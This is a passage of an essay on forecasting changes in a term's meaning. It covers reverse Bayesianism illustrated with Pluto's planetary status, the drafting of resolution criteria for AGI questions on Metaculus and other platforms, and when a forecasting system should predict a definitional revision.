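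In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are simple propositions that cannot both be true, the ratio of their probabilities should be the same before and after the person thinks of the new possibility:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is the old probability and P⁺ is the new one. Someone who thought a German film twice as likely as a French one should still think so after realising that the film could be a drama.

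Suppose a forecaster has considered only two definitions of "planet" and then hears of Margot and colleagues' proposal, which would set a minimum mass of nearly eight times Pluto's. The forecaster gives the proposal a 30 per cent chance of being adopted.

| | Current definition | Geophysical definition | Minimum mass | Pluto counts as a planet in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | not considered | 21% |
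| After, by reverse Bayesianism | 56% | 14% | 30% | 15% |
| After, if the proposal takes support only from the current definition | 50% | 20% | 30% | 21% |

The last row breaks the rule, because the ratio of the first two definitions falls from 4 to 2.5. It may still be the more sensible response, because the people behind the new proposal care about orbits, so the proposal competes mainly with the current definition. A defender of the rule could reply that the forecaster has also learned who supports the proposal, and that this ordinary evidence changes the ratio. In practice, people usually learn of a new definition and its supporters together.

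Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In their view, someone who thinks of a new possibility replaces the whole set of possibilities and may come to understand the old ones differently, so no clear line separates the beliefs that should change from those that should stay the same. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to other counterexamples by treating revising the set and assigning probabilities to it as separate stages. Schipper (2025) shows that a person with slight doubts about their original probabilities may seem to violate reverse Bayesianism, because a new possibility can lead them to switch to another set of probabilities.

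When a system that forecasts meanings learns of a new meaning, it therefore has to work out which of the old meanings the new one would replace, rather than rely on a fixed formula.

### Resolution criteria

Forecasting platforms face this problem with their resolution criteria, the rules for deciding a question's outcome. Question writers try to anticipate complications, but even professionally written questions are often disputed or annulled. Under the rules for Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, a question about a 2025 AI competition, a disqualified entry would not count, and the closing date would move if the organisers postponed their deadline. The draft criteria for *AGI When?*, a market on Manifold, came with a warning that they might change "to better match the spirit of the question".

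"AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question opened on the platform that January, sets four conditions for a single system instead of relying on the term. The system has to do well on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, learn a difficult Atari game, and pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In a Turing test, judges converse with people and a machine and try to identify the machine.

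The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest, last ran in 2019, in a very different format. In September 2021 Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later, probably because the contest no longer existed. The 2020 question remained valid because it requires only a test of the same type, not the prize itself.

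That condition may still be the hardest to meet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that it is the only one of the four in which people try to make the system fail. A judge could identify many commercial chatbots by asking for something their makers forbid. Somebody also has to organise the test, so the question could stay open long after AI systems have become more capable than the question's writers imagined.

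After mid-May 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open. The median forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. An earlier median was 16 April 2027, so the median had moved more than four months later while AI was advancing quickly.

Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, be able to direct a robot to assemble a model Ferrari or "the equivalent", and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. For the Turing test, one "sufficiently similar" demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider it well designed. This flexible wording lets the question outlast a particular toy or contest, but it also makes the outcome depend on somebody's later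 judgement. The median forecast was September 2032 in mid-March 2026 and 8 November 2030 in the later listing.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of criteria. In the later listing, the chance of "AGI by the end of 2028" is between 50 and 75 per cent by the weaker criteria and between 25 and 50 per cent by the stricter ones.

People have begun to use "AGI" for systems that already exist. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them defined AGI and that no test of it is generally accepted.

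Naming a benchmark does not fully solve the problem either. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A question that required "at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" would need to specify which set-up counts.

Another way to avoid disputes over meaning is to ask what somebody will say. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and resolved the question as "No". The answer depended only on whether OpenAI made that claim, so nobody had to decide what AGI is.

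### When to forecast a revision

A world model should use a term's present meaning when the user asks about the world now. If a patient with a blood pressure of 135/85 asks whether they have hypertension under their doctor's guideline, the model should apply the guideline's current threshold, even if it predicts that a committee will lower that threshold next year. The model can mention the predicted change separately.

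Forecasting a revision is useful when the future label matters to the user. A publisher planning a textbook for use until 2050 may want to know whether "The solar system has eight planets" will look out of date. The system can give a reasonable forecast if the main proposals are known and an identifiable group will choose between them. It should show the probability it gives to each definition, so that the publisher can update the probabilities after the International Astronomical Union's next assembly. It should also specify whose usage it is forecasting, since planetary scientists may not follow the union.

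Sometimes the system should decline to give a single number. Suppose the publisher will print the sentence only if the chance that Pluto returns is below 25 per cent. The range of 19 to 29 per cent includes that limit, and any exact figure would depend on a guess about definitions that nobody has proposed. The system should report the range and explain why it can't narrow it.

If someone asks where Pluto belongs in the best classification astronomers will ever find, even a range would mean little, because nobody can list the candidate classifications or name a date for checking the answer. The system could instead compare existing proposals by what each helps astronomers explain.
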